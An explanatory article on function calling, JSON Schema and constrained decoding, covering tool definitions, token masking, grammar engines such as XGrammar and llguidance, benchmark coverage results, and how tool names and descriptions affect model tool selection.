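# Function calling, JSON schemas and constrained decoding as formal interfaces to language models

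## What are function calling, JSON schemas and constrained decoding?

Function calling, JSON schemas and constrained decoding are techniques for connecting a language model to ordinary software. A language model outputs text, but most programs can do little with free text. A calendar program, for example, needs a person, a time and a duration in separate fields, each in a format it can process. In function calling, also called tool use, a developer describes functions to the model, and the model can respond with the name of a function and its arguments. Ordinary software then runs the function. A JSON schema specifies which arguments are acceptable in a form that software can read. Constrained decoding enforces a schema while the model generates its response, by ruling out every next piece of text that would violate it.

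The three are separable, though people often treat them as one thing, partly because a single request to a current model can use all of them. OpenAI released function calling in June 2023 but did not add constrained decoding against a developer's schema until August 2024. In between, the arguments in a function call might not match the schema. A developer can also require a fixed format when there is no function to call, for instance to extract names and dates from an email. A response that must match a schema, with or without a function call, is called structured output.

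### Tokens, JSON and sets of strings

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a fragment of text such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or several punctuation marks. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, software draws one of them, which is called sampling, and the model continues from the lengthened text. By default any token can come next, as OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains, so a model can produce a curly brace where the syntax doesn't allow one. A program that expects well-formed data then stops with an error, even though a human reader would skip over the mistake.

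The data format in question is nearly always JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a plain-text notation built from strings, numbers, true, false, null, ordered lists, and "objects", which are sets of name/value pairs in curly braces:

```json
{"attendee": "Leo", "duration_minutes": 30}
```

*The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, from TC39, the committee that maintains the JavaScript language, deliberately defines only which texts count as JSON. It assigns no meaning to "attendee" or to 30, so the sender and receiver have to agree on those meanings.

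JSON is a formal language in the mathematical sense, which is simply a set of strings. A grammar, a finite set of rules, determines exactly which strings belong to it. This is useful because a program can apply the rules to a string and return yes or no, without judgement or any knowledge of the world. Nobody has such a test for English, let alone for sensible requests in English.

The set of all JSON texts is far too large for most purposes. *What is a schema?*, an introduction from the project that maintains JSON Schema, points out that a person can be written down in JSON in many equally valid ways, so an application that wants "a JSON record for a person" has to specify the fields and how to represent their values. JSON Schema is a standard language for specifying fields, types and permitted values. *JSON Schema*, a draft specification by Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026), describes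 a schema as the notation of a grammar, and hence as the description of a set of JSON documents. The schema `true` describes the set of all JSON documents, the schema `false` describes the empty set, and all schemas of practical interest describe sets in between. A validator is a program that tests whether a document is in the set.

The draft also says that a validator must consider only the schema and the document. A schema can therefore require `attendee` to be a string, but the validator cannot check whether the user knows anyone called Leo.

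### One function call from start to finish

Suppose a developer is building an assistant that can put meetings in a calendar. The developer writes a function `create_meeting` in an ordinary programming language, and then a tool definition, which presents the function to the model. In the format of OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, it could look like this:

```json
{
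  "type": "function",
  "name": "create_meeting",
  "description": "Create a meeting in the user's calendar and invite one person.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "attendee": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Name of the person to invite"
      },
      "start": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Local start time, e.g. 2026-10-05T09:30"
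      },
      "duration_minutes": {
        "type": "integer",
        "enum": [15, 30, 45, 60],
        "description": "Length of the meeting in minutes"
      }
    },
    "required": ["attendee", "start", "duration_minutes"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

Everything under `parameters` is a JSON schema. It describes an object with exactly three fields, all required. `enum` lists the permitted values, so a meeting can last only 15, 30, 45 or 60 minutes. The last line, `strict`, turns on constrained decoding.

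Now the user types, "Set up a 30-minute meeting with Leo on Thursday at 2." The application sends this sentence to the model with the tool definition and a line stating that today is Wednesday 7 October 2026, so that the model can work out which date "Thursday" means. The function stays on the developer's machine. OpenAI's servers insert the definition into the model's input as text, in a syntax the company has trained the model on.

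The model does not have to call anything. By default it can produce no call, one call or several, and had the user left out the time, a plain question in return would have been a reasonable response. Here it emits a call:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "name": "create_meeting",
  "arguments": "{\"attendee\": \"Leo\", \"start\": \"2026-10-08T14:00\", \"duration_minutes\": 30}"
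}
```

(The value of `arguments` is a string that contains JSON, hence the backslashes.) The calendar has not changed yet. A function call is text that proposes an action, and the application decides what to do with it.

Next, ordinary code reads the arguments and checks them. Does `start` parse as a time? The schema above accepts any string there, including "soon". Does the address book contain exactly one Leo? Is the slot free? A careful application also asks the user to confirm, as OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the announcement that launched the feature, advised for actions with real-world impact such as sending an email. An invitation to Leo would seem to qualify. Then the code runs `create_meeting` and packs up the result:

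```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "output": "Created. Leo has received an invitation."
}
```

The application sends this back to the model along with the earlier messages, and the `call_id` matches the result to its call. The model then replies to the user, or emits another call if the task needs one. This can repeat as many times as necessary. If the result had been "two people named Leo in address book", the model could have asked which one the user meant.

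Only the model's output to the program has to fit a schema. The program can reply with JSON, an error code or a plain sentence. OpenAI leaves the choice to the developer because the model will interpret the string in any case.

### Four strengths of control

How sure can the developer be that the arguments arrive in the right form? That depends on which of four methods the application uses.

The weakest method is to tell the model in the prompt to answer only with a JSON object containing `attendee`, `start` and `duration_minutes`. The model may still wrap the object in a friendly sentence, omit a field or get a type wrong. Anthropic's guide *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs the number 2 for its passengers and gets "two". Training makes such errors rarer. In 2024 OpenAI reported that a model it had trained specifically on complicated schemas matched them 93%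 of the time on OpenAI's own benchmark, while a GPT-4 version from the previous year scored under 40%. Both models are long out of date and current ones presumably do better, but even very rare errors will occur in an application that makes a million calls a day.

A JSON mode guarantees only that the output parses as JSON, barring interruptions. For example, `{"who": "Leo", "length": "half an hour"}` parses but is useless to `create_meeting`. JSON also allows whitespace before the first brace, and OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns that a model in JSON mode may emit whitespace until it reaches its length limit unless it is explicitly instructed to write JSON. Function calls without `strict` on OpenAI's platform have roughly the same guarantee, because JSON mode is always on for them and adherence to the schema is "best effort".

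With validation and retry, the model writes freely and a validator tests the finished output. If the output fails, the application asks again. Malformed arguments never reach the calendar, so the calendar is as well protected as it would be under any other guarantee on this list. However, the developer has no assurance that valid arguments will ever arrive, and every attempt takes time and costs money. Unlike the other methods, this one allows any program to serve as the check, so the check can cover whether Thursday at 2 is free. Under JSON Schema, complex data formats are expected to need two rounds of checking for this reason, one for structure and one for meaning, with the second probably written in a general-purpose programming language.

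Constrained decoding prevents the model from producing malformed output. Software converts the schema into a grammar and, before each token is chosen, sets the probability of every token the grammar doesn't allow to zero. In the calendar tool above, once the model has written the field name `duration_minutes` and its colon, the only values it can write are 15, 30, 45 and 60. The output fits the schema on the first attempt, with some exceptions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists safety refusals, which may not fit the schema, output that is cut off at its length limit, and `enum` values, which may be capitalized differently. OpenAI also lists the first two. Both companies support only part of JSON Schema. Anthropic's version doesn't support numerical minimums or maximums, so a developer who wants to limit durations has to list the allowed values, as the calendar tool does.

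JSON mode and constrained decoding can also fail badly, though it is hard to say how often. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, said that failures under them are "rarer but more catastrophic", because the model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

Anthropic tells developers that strict mode removes the need to validate and retry tool calls. This is roughly true for types and missing fields, but not for checking the address book or whether a slot is free. None of the four methods does much to prevent a wrong value of the right type. If the model writes 60 where the user said 30, the call is still schema-valid. The application's own checks would probably pass it too, since an hour with Leo is an ordinary meeting and the calendar doesn't record what the user asked for.

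### A formal interface, adopted de facto

A formal interface is a boundary between two components where a program can decide whether a message is acceptable. The schema of `create_meeting` creates one between the model and the calendar software, but there is none between the user and the model. No program can reject "Set up a 30-minute meeting with Leo on Thursday at 2" as ill-formed, and the user might have got the same result with "grab Leo for half an hour tomorrow after lunch". Getting from the request to the function call depends only on the model's learned mapping from words in context to what the speaker wants, and nobody has written down the rules for that mapping.

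These interfaces are standard through common practice, without an official decision. JSON itself is an official Internet Standard, set out in Bray (2017), *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, but JSON Schema is not yet one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the internet's technical standards as documents called RFCs. According to its *JSON Schema Working Group Charter* (2026), many organisations and commercial products rely on JSON Schema, although it has never appeared as an RFC. The project's maintainers had used IETF drafts as an unofficial way to publish because the official process was too slow for them, according to JSON Schema (2026). A working group began in April 2026 and is due to request publication of a proposed standard by the end of May 2027, according to the IETF's *JSON Schema (jsonschema)* (2026).

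The format of function calls is even less standardized. Each company documents its own, though the formats are much alike. OpenAI, for example, puts the schema under `parameters`, while Anthropic puts it under `input_schema`. The practice started from a practical problem, not from a theory of what users mean or how much meaning a schema can hold. Developers needed a more reliable way to connect a model to their tools, and the function calling that OpenAI announced in 2023 solved much of that problem. One example in the announcement turns "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday" into a call to `send_email` with two strings, `to` and `body`.

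These interfaces don't settle how to divide the work between the schema and the model. In the calendar tool, the schema lists the permitted durations, while the model chooses Leo, works out which date "Thursday" means and interprets "at 2" as the afternoon. The developer could have divided the work differently, for example by replacing the free-text name with a list of identifiers from the address book, or by dropping the schema and letting the model write a sentence for a person to act on. What must people state formally when they want a machine to act for them, and what can they leave to a model to interpret?

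## How does a decoder force a model's output to match a schema?

Constrained decoding leaves the model as it is and works on the decoder, the ordinary software that turns the model's scores into text. The procedure is:

1. Compile the schema into a grammar or an automaton, an abstract machine that reads a string piece by piece and accepts or rejects it.
2. Set the parser state, which records how far into the grammar the output has got, to the start.
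3. Work out from the parser state which tokens the grammar allows next. This is the token mask.
4. Run the model to get a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and set the probability of every forbidden token to zero.
5. Renormalise, which means scaling up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1.
6. Sample a token, append it to the output, update the parser state and return to step 3. Stop when the sampled token is the marker that ends the output.

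*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives this loop in thirteen lines of pseudocode. Nearly all the difficulty is in computing the mask quickly.

When is a token allowed? The decoder can't simply test whether the output is valid so far, because half a JSON object is never valid JSON. It has to test whether the output could still become valid. Yongmin Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define this exactly. Let $L$ be the set of strings that match the schema, $V$ the vocabulary and $s$ the output so far. The allowed tokens are

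$$A(s) = \{\, v \in V : \text{some string } y \text{ exists for which } s\,v\,y \in L \,\}$$

where $s\,v\,y$ is the three strings joined together. The end marker is a special case, allowed only when $s$ already belongs to $L$. If $p(v \mid s)$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $v$, the decoder samples from

$$q(v \mid s) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p(v \mid s)}{\sum_{u \in A(s)} p(u \mid s)} & \text{if } v \in A(s) \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

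In practice, engines zero the probabilities of forbidden tokens and renormalise the rest in one operation. A model outputs a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. An engine sets the logit of each forbidden token to $-\infty$, whose exponential is 0, so softmax gives that token zero probability and the probabilities of the allowed tokens sum to 1. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) note in *XGrammar*, a paper on an open-source engine of that name, that this keeps the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens. If one of them was nine times as likely as another before masking, it still is afterwards.

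### A one-field schema, token by token

OpenAI explained its own method in 2024 with a schema that has a single numeric field:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": { "value": { "type": "number" } },
  "required": ["value"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The token `{` is allowed at the start of the output but not after `{"val`, so the decoder must recompute the mask after every token.

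Suppose a user asks how many minutes the meeting with Leo will last, and the right answer is 30. The table shows how the decoder generates the output under this schema, step by step. The vocabulary and probabilities are invented, and the decoder happens to draw the most probable allowed token each time.

| Output so far | Model's probabilities | After masking and renormalising |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `The` 0.55, `30` 0.25, `{"` 0.15, `{` 0.05 | `{"` 0.75, `{` 0.25 |
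| `{"` | `value` 0.60, `duration` 0.35, `val` 0.05 | `value` 0.92, `val` 0.08 |
| `{"value` | `":` 0.90, `"` 0.06, `_minutes` 0.04 | `":` 0.94, `"` 0.06 |
| `{"value":` | `"` 0.50, `30` 0.36, `thirty` 0.10, `60` 0.04 | `30` 0.90, `60` 0.10 |
| `{"value":30` | ` minutes` 0.50, `}` 0.44, `,` 0.05, `0` 0.01 | `}` 0.98, `0` 0.02 |
| `{"value":30}` | end marker 0.80, ` Let` 0.20 | end marker 1.00 |

In the fourth row, the model's most likely token is a quotation mark, perhaps to begin "half an hour". The schema requires a number there, so the mask removes the quotation mark and 30 becomes the most likely continuation. In the fifth row, the schema forbids a comma because `additionalProperties` is false and no second field can follow, but it allows the token `0` because 300 is also a valid number. The mask discards a lot of probability in some rows (80% in the first), and experiments are needed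 to determine whether this makes answers worse.

### Why nested data needs a stack

A finite-state machine is enough to enforce this schema. Such a machine has a fixed number of states, a table for moving between them, and no other memory. The sets of strings that finite-state machines can recognise are called regular languages. Regular expressions, the search patterns that many text editors offer, describe the same languages. Leaving aside whitespace and some variants of number notation, the schema above amounts to the regular expression

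```
\{"value":-?[0-9]+(\.[0-9]+)?\}
```

The schema of `create_meeting` is regular too, though its expression would be much longer.

A finite-state machine cannot fully enforce a recursive schema, which is one that refers to itself. One example from OpenAI describes a web page as an element with a list of `children`, each of which is an element with its own children. A page can therefore nest to any depth, and the output must close every bracket it opens. Suppose a machine with 100 states reads 101 opening brackets. There are more depths than states, so at least two depths put the machine in the same state. It will then accept the same number of closing brackets after both, although that number is wrong for one of them.

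A context-free grammar can handle this because its rules can refer to each other in a circle:

```
element   →  {"type": TYPE, "children": []}
element   →  {"type": TYPE, "children": [elements]}
elements  →  element
elements  →  element, elements
```

Such a grammar corresponds to a pushdown automaton, which is a finite-state machine with a stack. When the automaton enters a nested element, it saves its return point on top of the stack, and it removes that return point when the element closes. The stack can grow without limit.

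JSON is context-free but not regular, because its lists and objects can nest without limit. A schema with fixed nesting describes a simpler language, so an engine without a stack can enforce many schemas but can't enforce "any valid JSON". A developer who can accept a maximum depth can also write out each level of a recursive schema separately, which makes the schema regular but longer. OpenAI presented support for recursive schemas as an advantage of its grammar-based approach in 2024, while Anthropic currently lists them as unsupported and returns an error for them.

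### Tokens that cross grammar boundaries

The rules of a grammar consist of characters, or of symbols such as "string" and "comma", but the model's tokens correspond to neither. A tokeniser builds its vocabulary from fragments that are common in text, so one token may finish one symbol and start the next. The token `":` in the table closes a field name and also supplies the colon. A token like `"}],` would end a string, an object and a list and then begin the next item. A token can also be smaller than a character, because an accented letter or an emoji takes up several bytes and a token may contain only some of them. XGrammar's automaton therefore reads bytes instead of characters.

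The obvious way to compute a mask is to test every token in the vocabulary by feeding its characters to a copy of the automaton and checking whether the automaton gets stuck. This gives the right answer, but the engine has to test the whole vocabulary at every step, and Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 3 about 262,000. When Dong and colleagues ran a pushdown automaton this way on unrestricted JSON, each mask took about 66 milliseconds. In their serving tests, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters needed only about 6 milliseconds to produce a token, so computing the mask would take roughly ten times as long as running the model.

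Engines avoid this by doing most of the work in advance. For a finite-state machine, this is simple in principle, since an engine can list the allowed tokens for each state once and look up the list during generation. A pushdown automaton has infinitely many possible stacks, so an engine can't make a complete list.

XGrammar avoids the problem for most tokens, because their validity doesn't depend on the whole stack. Inside a string, the token `hello` is valid whatever surrounds the string. The token `"}` is harder, since it ends the string and then closes an object, and only the stack shows whether the string was in an object or in a list. With Llama 3.1's vocabulary and the JSON grammar, 1,134 tokens, under 1%, depend on context in this way. XGrammar works out beforehand whether each of the others is valid and stores the result. It also works out what can follow each rule anywhere in the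 grammar and rejects in advance any of these context-dependent tokens that fit none of the continuations, which leaves about 120 to check against the stack.

This and some further optimisations cut the time per mask from 66 milliseconds to 0.018. Most of the gain comes from the stored masks. XGrammar also computes the mask on the CPU while the model runs on the GPU, so the remaining time adds little delay. In one of the team's tests, switching the constraint on raised the time per token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds.

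### The engines and what they cost

Outlines, a library whose method Brandon Willard and Rémi Louf published in 2023, converts a JSON schema into a regular expression and precomputes the allowed tokens for each state of the corresponding finite-state machine. It is the usual starting point for comparisons, and OpenAI named it among the open-source projects that inspired its own structured outputs. Constrained decoding is older than Outlines; Geng and colleagues cite work from 2019.

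Geng and colleagues timed several engines on real schemas, one request at a time, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 GPU. Without constraints, the model took 15 to 17 milliseconds per token. The first three rows of the table give their medians across five sets of schemas. XGrammar didn't work with the same inference software, so only its preparation time comes from their study. The figures for masks alone come from the papers on XGrammar and on parser stack classification.

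| Engine | Method | Preparation per schema | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | Finite-state machine with a list of allowed tokens for each state | 3.5–8 s | 30–47 ms, including the model |
| llama.cpp | Pushdown automaton, tests the whole vocabulary at each step | about 0.05 s | 27–30 ms, including the model |
| Guidance (llguidance) | Earley parser, skips groups of tokens that share a forbidden beginning | 0.01 s or less | 6–9 ms, including the model; about 0.07 ms for the mask alone |
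| XGrammar (2024) | Pushdown automaton with stored masks | 0.1–0.3 s | under 0.04 ms for the mask alone, by its developers' measurement |
| Parser stack classification | Finite-state machine that reads the parser's stack | 28–53 s | about 0.002 ms for the mask alone |

Guidance is a library for programming with language models. Its engine, llguidance, uses an Earley parser, which tracks every reading of the text that is still possible and so can handle grammars where several rules fit at once. In some of the benchmark's tests, Guidance took less than half as long per token as generation without constraints, because a schema often leaves only one continuation. After `{"` in the one-field example, the output must continue with `value":`, apart from optional whitespace, so the engine can insert that text without running the model for each token. Guidance did best on most of the benchmark's measures,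 but the benchmark's code is in the Guidance project's own repository.

Published timings for XGrammar differ by a factor of around a thousand. Its developers report under 0.04 milliseconds per mask on JSON schemas, whereas Yongmin Li and colleagues measured between 26 and 54 milliseconds. Li's team used different schemas, a different processor and a later version of XGrammar with a different parser. That version may also build its masks during generation. If so, the first visit to each part of a grammar is slow, and a test with only three or four examples per schema would offer few chances to reuse the masks. It is unclear which figure is typical, so a developer who needs to know would have to measure on their own schemas.

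Agents, applications in which a model makes many tool calls in a row, may offer dozens or even hundreds of tools in one request and a different selection in the next. An engine that stores its work per complete grammar can therefore hardly ever reuse it. In *XGrammar-2*, Linzhang Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) give each part of a grammar a fingerprint computed from its structure, so that two tools with the same kind of date field, for example, can share the masks for it. Their engine also postpones most masks until the output reaches the part of the grammar that needs them, and computes some of the slowest ones while the model is still processing the prompt. They report compilation more than six times as fast as in earlier engines.

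XGrammar-2 can also switch the constraint on and off within one response. The model writes free text until it produces one of certain tags. For example, if it writes `<function=get_weather>`, the engine enforces the schema of that function's arguments until they are complete, then lets the model write freely again. The grammar therefore constrains the format of a call but not whether the model makes one.

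Parser stack classification, from August 2026, removes the remaining checks during generation. Yongmin Li and colleagues prove that, for any token, the parser states and stacks that allow it form a regular language. So although the grammar itself needs a stack, a finite-state machine can read that stack once and produce the complete mask, in time that doesn't depend on vocabulary size. The method works only for deterministic grammars, in which the parser never has to follow two readings at once, but they argue that most programming languages and JSON schemas can be written that way.

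The method needs half a minute to a minute of preparation per schema. The paper estimates that it breaks even with llguidance after 20 to 40 seconds of generation, and recommends it for new JSON schemas on that basis. This seems right for a schema that an application uses all day, but not for one that it uses once, because the user would wait half a minute for a call that may take a second. The estimate also comes from small models, with at most a billion parameters. For a larger model that needs 6 milliseconds per token, saving 0.07 milliseconds per token cuts generation time by about 1%. The saving grows when a server handles many requests together, because 256 masks at 0.07 milliseconds each take 18 milliseconds if a single processor thread computes them all.

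### How many real schemas the engines cover

Speed matters only for schemas an engine can enforce. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from function definitions, GitHub repositories, configuration files and other sources, and distinguished three kinds of coverage. Declared coverage is the share of schemas an engine accepts without an error. Empirical coverage is the share for which the output matched the schema in their tests. True coverage is the share for which the engine allows exactly the documents the schema allows, which nobody can establish by sampling outputs.

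For empirical coverage they generated one output per schema, with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters for the open-source engines, and counted it as a failure if compilation or generation took more than 40 seconds. The results, in per cent:

| Schemas | No constraint | Guidance | llama.cpp | XGrammar | Outlines | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function definitions | 90 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 95 | 89 |
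| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65 | 86 | 75 | 79 | 59 | 29 |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38 | 69 | 57 | 52 | 29 | 12 |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13 | 41 | 39 | 28 | 3 | 9 |
| Kubernetes configuration | 56 | 91 | 76 | 7 | 57 | 21 |

Even this tiny model matched 90% of ordinary function definitions without any constraint, and the best engine added six percentage points. No engine handled half of the largest GitHub schemas in the test. Google's Gemini covered 86% of the function definitions, 7% of the smallest GitHub schemas in the table and almost none of the rest. The figures for OpenAI and Gemini aren't strictly comparable with the others because those services run their own models.

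OpenAI's low numbers mostly reflect schemas it refused. Of those it accepted, between 92% and 100% led to valid output, depending on the set. XGrammar accepted 69% of the largest GitHub schemas, but only 41% of those led to valid output. The official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of features, shows a similar contrast between two open-source engines. XGrammar had compilation errors in only 3 categories, but in 38 it let through at least one document that the schema forbids. Guidance had compilation errors in 25 categories and let a forbidden document through in one.

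For a developer, it is usually better if the engine rejects a schema containing a keyword it can't handle than if it silently ignores the keyword. An error message reveals the problem at once. If the engine ignores the keyword, the model may well comply anyway, and the developer may not notice the gap until an output violates the constraint. Geng and colleagues consider it legitimate to leave some constraints to the model, provided this is disclosed.

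These results are from January 2025 and the engines have changed since, so the ranking may be out of date. The tests of parser stack classification don't update it. Most engines in those tests handled over 99% of the JSON examples correctly, but the researchers had kept only schemas that their reference parser could already process.

### Where the guarantee stops

Anthropic currently supports a subset of JSON Schema that includes the basic types, lists of permitted values, alternatives between types, and common string formats such as dates and email addresses. The subset excludes limits on string length and most limits on list length, as well as the recursive schemas and numerical bounds already mentioned. Some of these limits are awkward for a grammar because it works on characters. For example, a grammar has to express "an integer from 15 to 60" as a 1 followed by a digit from 5 to 9, a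 digit from 2 to 5 followed by any digit, or 60.

Anthropic's software libraries offer a workaround. If a field has a minimum of 100, most of the library helpers remove the minimum from the schema, add the text `{minimum: 100}` to the field's description and send the result to the model. Some of them then check the response against the original schema. Because the grammar no longer enforces the minimum, the model has to follow it as an instruction, and the developer may still have to retry if it doesn't.

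Anthropic also limits the size of the grammar. One request can include at most 20 strict tools, which together can have at most 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters that accept more than one type. Anthropic says each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar, because it can be present or absent. The company advises developers with many tools to make only the critical ones strict. It also fixes the order of the fields, with required fields before optional ones, although JSON Schema doesn't require any order.

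The first request with a new schema is slower. In 2024 OpenAI put the delay at under 10 seconds for typical schemas and up to a minute for complex ones. Anthropic stops a compilation after 180 seconds and keeps a finished grammar for 24 hours after its last use. Changing the schema's structure requires a new compilation, but rewording a description doesn't, because the grammar doesn't include descriptions.

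Even with a correct grammar, the output may be incomplete. The mask ensures that a valid ending exists after every token, but not that the model reaches one before the length limit. Inside a string, almost any token is allowed, so a model can keep writing until the provider cuts it off mid-object. Both companies flag truncated responses and safety refusals, and an application should check for these flags before parsing the output.

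A wrongly capitalised value comes with no such signal. In Anthropic's example, the schema permits "Conversation topic 3", but the model may return "Conversation Topic 3". A program that compares the two strings exactly will find no match.

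## Which parts of a tool definition are formal, and which must the model interpret?

When OpenAI announced structured outputs in 2024, its first example was a tool for searching a table of orders. The tool's name is `query`, its description is "Execute a query.", and it runs in strict mode, so the decoder enforces its schema. A message from the developer gives the date as 6 August 2024. The user then asks for "all my orders in may of last year", but only those that were "fulfilled" and didn't arrive "on time". One reasonable response would be a call with these arguments:

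```json
{
  "table_name": "orders",
  "columns": ["id", "ordered_at", "expected_delivery_date", "delivered_at"],
  "conditions": [
    {"column": "ordered_at", "operator": ">=", "value": "2023-05-01"},
    {"column": "ordered_at", "operator": "<", "value": "2023-06-01"},
    {"column": "status", "operator": "=", "value": "fulfilled"},
    {"column": "delivered_at", "operator": ">",
     "value": {"column_name": "expected_delivery_date"}}
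  ],
  "order_by": "asc"
}
```

The schema fixes some of this and leaves the rest to the model:

| Part of the call | What the schema enforces | What the model has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| `table_name` | `orders` is the only option | Nothing |
| `columns` | Names from a list of seven | What the user wants to see |
| `column` in a condition | Any string | Which column each phrase refers to |
| `operator` | One of six comparison signs | The direction of the comparison |
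| `value` | A string, a number or a reference to another column | The dates, the status, and what "on time" means |
| `order_by` | `asc` or `desc` | A preference the user never expressed |

The orders table has five date columns, and "in May" could refer to most of them. People probably mean the day they placed the order, but someone chasing a late parcel might mean the day it should have arrived. "Fulfilled" is presumably a value of the `status` column, but the definition doesn't list its possible values. If the database uses "shipped" or "completed" instead, the call above is schema-valid but finds nothing.

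No column records lateness, so the model has to infer that an order is late if `delivered_at` is after `expected_delivery_date`. The schema allows this comparison because a column can be compared with another column. But it also allows the plain string `"expected_delivery_date"` as the value, which would compare a date with text.

The schema also gives the model no way to search for orders without a delivery date, because `value` can't be null and none of the six operators tests for an empty value. The user may have wanted these orders, since they include any that never arrived. In SQL, the usual language for database queries, a comparison with an empty value is never true, so the call above would miss them if the application translates it into SQL in the obvious way. The model could instead leave out the last condition, fetch all the orders from May and pick out the late ones itself.

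The word "my" limits the request to the user's own orders, but none of the listed columns identifies a customer. Either the application adds that restriction from the user's login or the model has to invent a column. The schema allows an invented column because it accepts any string as the column in a condition, even though it limits the columns to display to a list of seven. A condition on `customer_id` or `fulfilled_at` satisfies the schema whether or not the column exists. An empty list of conditions also satisfies it, and would match every order in the table.

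`order_by` has the opposite problem. The schema requires it even though the user didn't ask for any order, so the model has to pick one of the two values. These specify only a sort direction, so the application has to choose the column. This is harmless for a list of late parcels, but less so in a tool that returns only the first ten results.

A developer could prevent nonexistent columns and statuses by listing the permitted columns in both places and the possible values of `status`. The model would still have to determine whether "in May" refers to the order or the delivery.

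### Natural language in a formal shell

Suppose the developer renames `delivered_at` to `c4` and `expected_delivery_date` to `c3`, gives the other fields similar names and deletes the description. The new schema is just as formal. It accepts the same calls with the new names, and the decoder enforces it equally well. But the definition no longer gives the model any indication of which columns to compare.

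In JSON Schema, `description` is an annotation, so it has no effect on which documents pass validation. Field names do affect validation, but a validator only checks that their characters match. If the developer swapped the labels `shipped_at` and `delivered_at` by mistake, validation would not catch the error, and the model would query the wrong column.

Names and descriptions are therefore an informal specification inside a formal one. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, describe a tool description as both a requirement-like specification of the tool and a prompt that shapes the model's decisions. Programmers also write names and comments for each other, but a conventional program doesn't depend on the comments of the functions it calls. A model often has only a tool's name and description to rely on when working out what the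 tool does.

### What happens when only the words change

Several recent experiments measure this dependence by changing the words and keeping the types and the underlying function the same. The cleanest concerns the choice between tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting applications to tools on independently developed servers, and a model may find several tools that do the same job. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found 169 tools named `send_email` on public registries, with 78 different sets of parameters.

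They then offered five models pairs of email tools that differed in one respect, with 50 requests and a balanced order. If the difference didn't matter, each tool would get about half the calls. When one tool's recipient field was called `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the models chose that tool in only 1% to 10% of trials. When the field was called `receiver`, they chose it in 35% to 51%.

The drop looks more like sensible reading than fragility. The requests contained email addresses, while `recipient_id` suggests an internal identifier that the user hasn't supplied, so a human programmer would hesitate too. The drop disappeared when both tools had the same description for the field, which is consistent with this explanation. The models ran with reasoning off or at its minimum, and nobody executed the tools, so an agent that can reason for longer or test a tool might do better.

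The same inference can also mislead a model. In another comparison, the request included sending a copy to a second person, and only one tool had a `cc` field. All five models chose that tool every time. But when its recipient field was named `recipient_id`, three of the five chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials and otherwise called a tool that couldn't send the copy.

Tool names mattered much less in this study. When tools differed only in name, the models often chose the first one listed. Those names were all sensible, though, and replacing names with meaningless ones can do more damage, depending on the model and on what other information remains. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports a test that renamed 15 tools `tool_00` to `tool_14` but kept their descriptions and parameters. Qwen 3 4B still chose correctly every time, while the instruction-tuned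 Gemma 3 4B fell from 100% to 80%. In *Live API-Bench* (2025), agents did slightly worse with numbered function names on one collection of tools and failed severely on two others.

A tool name that works well for one model may work poorly for another. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, looked for names that suit the model that will use them. They showed a model the description of a tool or parameter, had it propose 32 names, and picked the one with the most near-duplicates among the others, on the theory that the model had seen such names often in training. In a small test of 105 single-turn cases, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool 68.6% of the time with the new names, up from 58.1%. Calls to plausible tools that didn't exist fell by 80%.

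Strict mode prevents that last error without any renaming, since Anthropic guarantees that every call names an available tool, but the model can still pick the wrong one.

The wording of descriptions also affects whether a model uses a tool at all. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Phi-4 called the same tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of episodes on graph problems, depending on which of three descriptions it got. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested edits that a developer might make to attract more calls. According to Li and colleagues' summary, some of these edits increased a tool's usage more than tenfold. A validator would not reject such edits, because they don't change the formal part of the schema.

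Field names can change the content of an answer. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) had seven small open models solve grade-school maths problems in JSON, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. The reasoning field was called `steps` in the baseline. Le then changed the name the decoder enforced to a sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step and show its reasoning. Because a model writes the field name before the value, the name becomes part of the text it continues from. Accuracy rose from 81% to 89% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 61% to 48% for Llama-3.2-3B.

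In that condition, the schema in the prompt still contained the name `steps`, so the models had to write a field name that contradicted their instructions, which may explain part of the drop. When the prompt and the decoder both used the long name, Llama-3.2-3B reached 68%. The effects were mostly smaller or uncertain on a harder set of problems, and it's unclear whether larger current models are as sensitive.

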